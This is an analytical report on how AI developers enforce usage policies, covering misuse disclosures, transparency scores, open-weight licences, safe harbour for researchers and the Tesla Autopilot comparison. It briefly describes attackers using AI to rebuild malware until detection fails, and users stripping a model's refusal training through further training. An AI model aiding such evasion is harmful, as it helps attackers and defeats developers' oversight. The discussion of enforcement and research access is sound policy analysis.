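Developers give much more detail about a small number of serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says these "aren't typical misuse". One suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators used AI to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it until those products no longer did.

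The report is good evidence that Anthropic investigates serious misuse and acts on what it finds. It also shows that people can do a lot before they lose access. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thieves had never agreed to any policy, and checking the legitimate customer's identity wouldn't have stopped them.

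Anthropic found none of this misuse on its Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit model training. It says these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. Stronger safeguards may well explain part of the result, but Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, which keeps many criminals away. The report also wouldn't include misuse that nobody detected.

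The number of cases doesn't measure how common such attacks are. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only a subset of its bans, which it chose because it had enough detail about the attackers' techniques.

Banning an account may not end an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account can switch to another company's model or one that runs on their own computer.

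### What developers disclose about enforcement

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. Klyman reports that in 2023 all ten developers in the index published the permitted, restricted and prohibited uses of their models. Only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users a justification when enforcing them.

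Disclosure improved in 2024, when several companies told the researchers how their policies worked and how they enforced them. Overall transparency then fell. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies at an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost five. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

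The fall is partly due to changes in the test. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, set stricter standards for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place. The overall score also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, so a company with a low score could still be fairly open about enforcement. But Wan and colleagues found that the use and impact of models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and a buyer needs that information to judge whether a policy works.

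Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups, reached a similar conclusion about misuse in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviews 13 organisations and more than 150 documents. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The report rates leading organisations' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate and the others' progress as limited.

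Developers have mostly been free to decide how strictly to enforce their own rules. Klyman noted in 2024 that neither the EU's AI Act nor the White House commitments required companies to enforce their usage policies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI did require providers to act against illegal use, including by warning users and suspending service to them. The EU has since begun requiring developers to have demonstrably effective safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

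### Open-weight models

Most of this enforcement depends on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer sees no prompts and has no account to suspend. Training the model to refuse certain requests still has some effect, but the user can often undo this with further training.

The developer has only the licence to rely on. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied licences with "behavioural-use clauses", which let people use and adapt a model as long as they avoid certain uses. In January 2024, about a quarter of the more than 170,000 models they examined on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had licences of this kind. Of these, 41,700 had a Responsible AI License, the best-known family of such licences, and 3,566 had Meta's Llama 2 licence, which has similar clauses.

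These figures measure how many models came with such a licence, not how many users obeyed it. Adherence is much harder to measure, because researchers can count licences on a public website but can't observe what people do with a model on their own machines. Some breaches are visible. For example, the licence for Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, forbids users from hosting it as a service for others. Customers have to be able to find such a service, but using the same model to write fraudulent emails leaves no comparable trace.

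McDuff and colleagues argue that the clauses deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because companies have legal teams that check the licences of the software they use. This is plausible for a bank, which has a reputation to protect and could face an injunction or damages, but much less so for an anonymous fraudster. The clauses therefore probably have the most effect on users who were already less likely to do serious harm.

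Enforcement against known offenders is uncertain too. When Klyman wrote, nobody had tested the legality of enforcing the restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, and few people had the job of enforcing them. Doubts about whether copyright protects model weights also make a lawsuit harder.

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under such licences. One said that writing a custom licence would have taken expertise and resources the team didn't have, and another said that users would struggle to tell slightly different licences apart. The paper recommends standard clauses that developers can adapt for fields such as medicine. Standard clauses would help willing users comply, but they wouldn't help developers find violators.

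A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can monitor its customers. The usage policy may therefore have some force on that service, but almost none when someone runs the same model privately. A developer's claim about safe use would have to specify which of these two settings it covers.

### Outside researchers

Outsiders could help test how well a developer's limits work, but its usage policy may forbid this. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Anthropic bans intentionally bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation.

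OpenAI also says that people may use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, subject to its rules on training other models. It doesn't explain how safety testing differs from evaluation. A researcher who ran the refusal benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* on a new OpenAI model without asking could be doing a permitted evaluation or a prohibited safety test. The test in which adults posed as a 13-year-old would be even harder to defend under the current wording, although it revealed a problem that OpenAI's own statistics don't show.

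A cautious university might drop such a project rather than risk losing its accounts. Klyman cites research by Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers with usage policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a commitment not to penalise good-faith researchers who follow certain rules. Some developers of research models have left out use restrictions because these could discourage people from testing the models for flaws.

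OpenAI and Anthropic don't give reasons for these clauses in their policies, but there are good ones. A researcher who tries to get instructions for a weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants to build it, and a successful method can spread quickly once someone publishes it. If researchers were exempt, criminals would claim to be researchers. Anthropic's September threat report describes an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them.

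For these reasons, a safe harbour could require checks on who the researchers are and what they plan to do. Researchers could register their accounts, avoid targeting real people and report dangerous findings to the developer before publishing them. Requiring the developer's permission for each project is more restrictive, because a company can refuse the people most likely to embarrass it. An independent body could decide who qualifies, though it would need enough expertise to recognise a dangerous proposal.

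Researchers have fewer problems testing open-weight models, because they can run them on their own computers without the risk of losing an account. The developer can't stop these tests, just as it can't detect criminals using the model this way.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise, is a well-documented example of a written limit that the product didn't fully enforce. In the manual, Tesla told owners to use the steering function on limited-access highways and to stay fully attentive, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere.

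The US National Transportation Safety Board objected to this arrangement in 2017, after investigating a fatal crash in Florida the year before in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. The board recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars after the federal road safety regulator found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver. Tesla could also suspend a driver's use of the steering function for repeatedly failing to pay attention, much as an AI developer suspends an account. The update still didn't restrict the function to the roads Tesla intended it for.

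#### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, including about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury found the company 33% responsible for the crash. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

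Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, particularly since the jury put most of the blame on the driver. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a group of business organisations also urges the court not to require manufacturers to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

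#### How far the comparison goes

The verdict shows that a jury can blame a user who ignored the rules and still hold the maker partly responsible. If the court upholds it, lawyers in chatbot cases will probably cite it when a developer relies on a rule that its product didn't enforce. But the verdict concerns one crash and doesn't establish that every unenforced limit makes a product defective.

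The investigators' recommendation that manufacturers use the product itself to enforce limits they have already set is more useful for judging usage policies. An AI developer can do this when the limit depends on something its software can detect, such as whether a user has requested an image of a real person without clothes. A ban on such images that the generator doesn't enforce is quite similar to a restriction on Autopilot that the car doesn't enforce.

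Many of the other limits in a usage policy are harder to build into the product. A car can use its location and a map to check what kind of road it is on, but a chatbot can't look up whether a marketing email is part of a fraud. A mistaken refusal can also be more disruptive, since a biologist may lose days of work when a model won't help, whereas a driver can still steer when the car won't activate Autopilot.

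Tesla's restriction was also about where the system was fit to operate, which is true of only some clauses in a usage policy.

AI developers may in one respect have more control than Tesla did in 2019, because they can examine conversations on their servers and change a hosted model for everyone at once. They lose that control when they release the weights, and they can't update downloaded copies the way Tesla could send its update to cars it had already sold.
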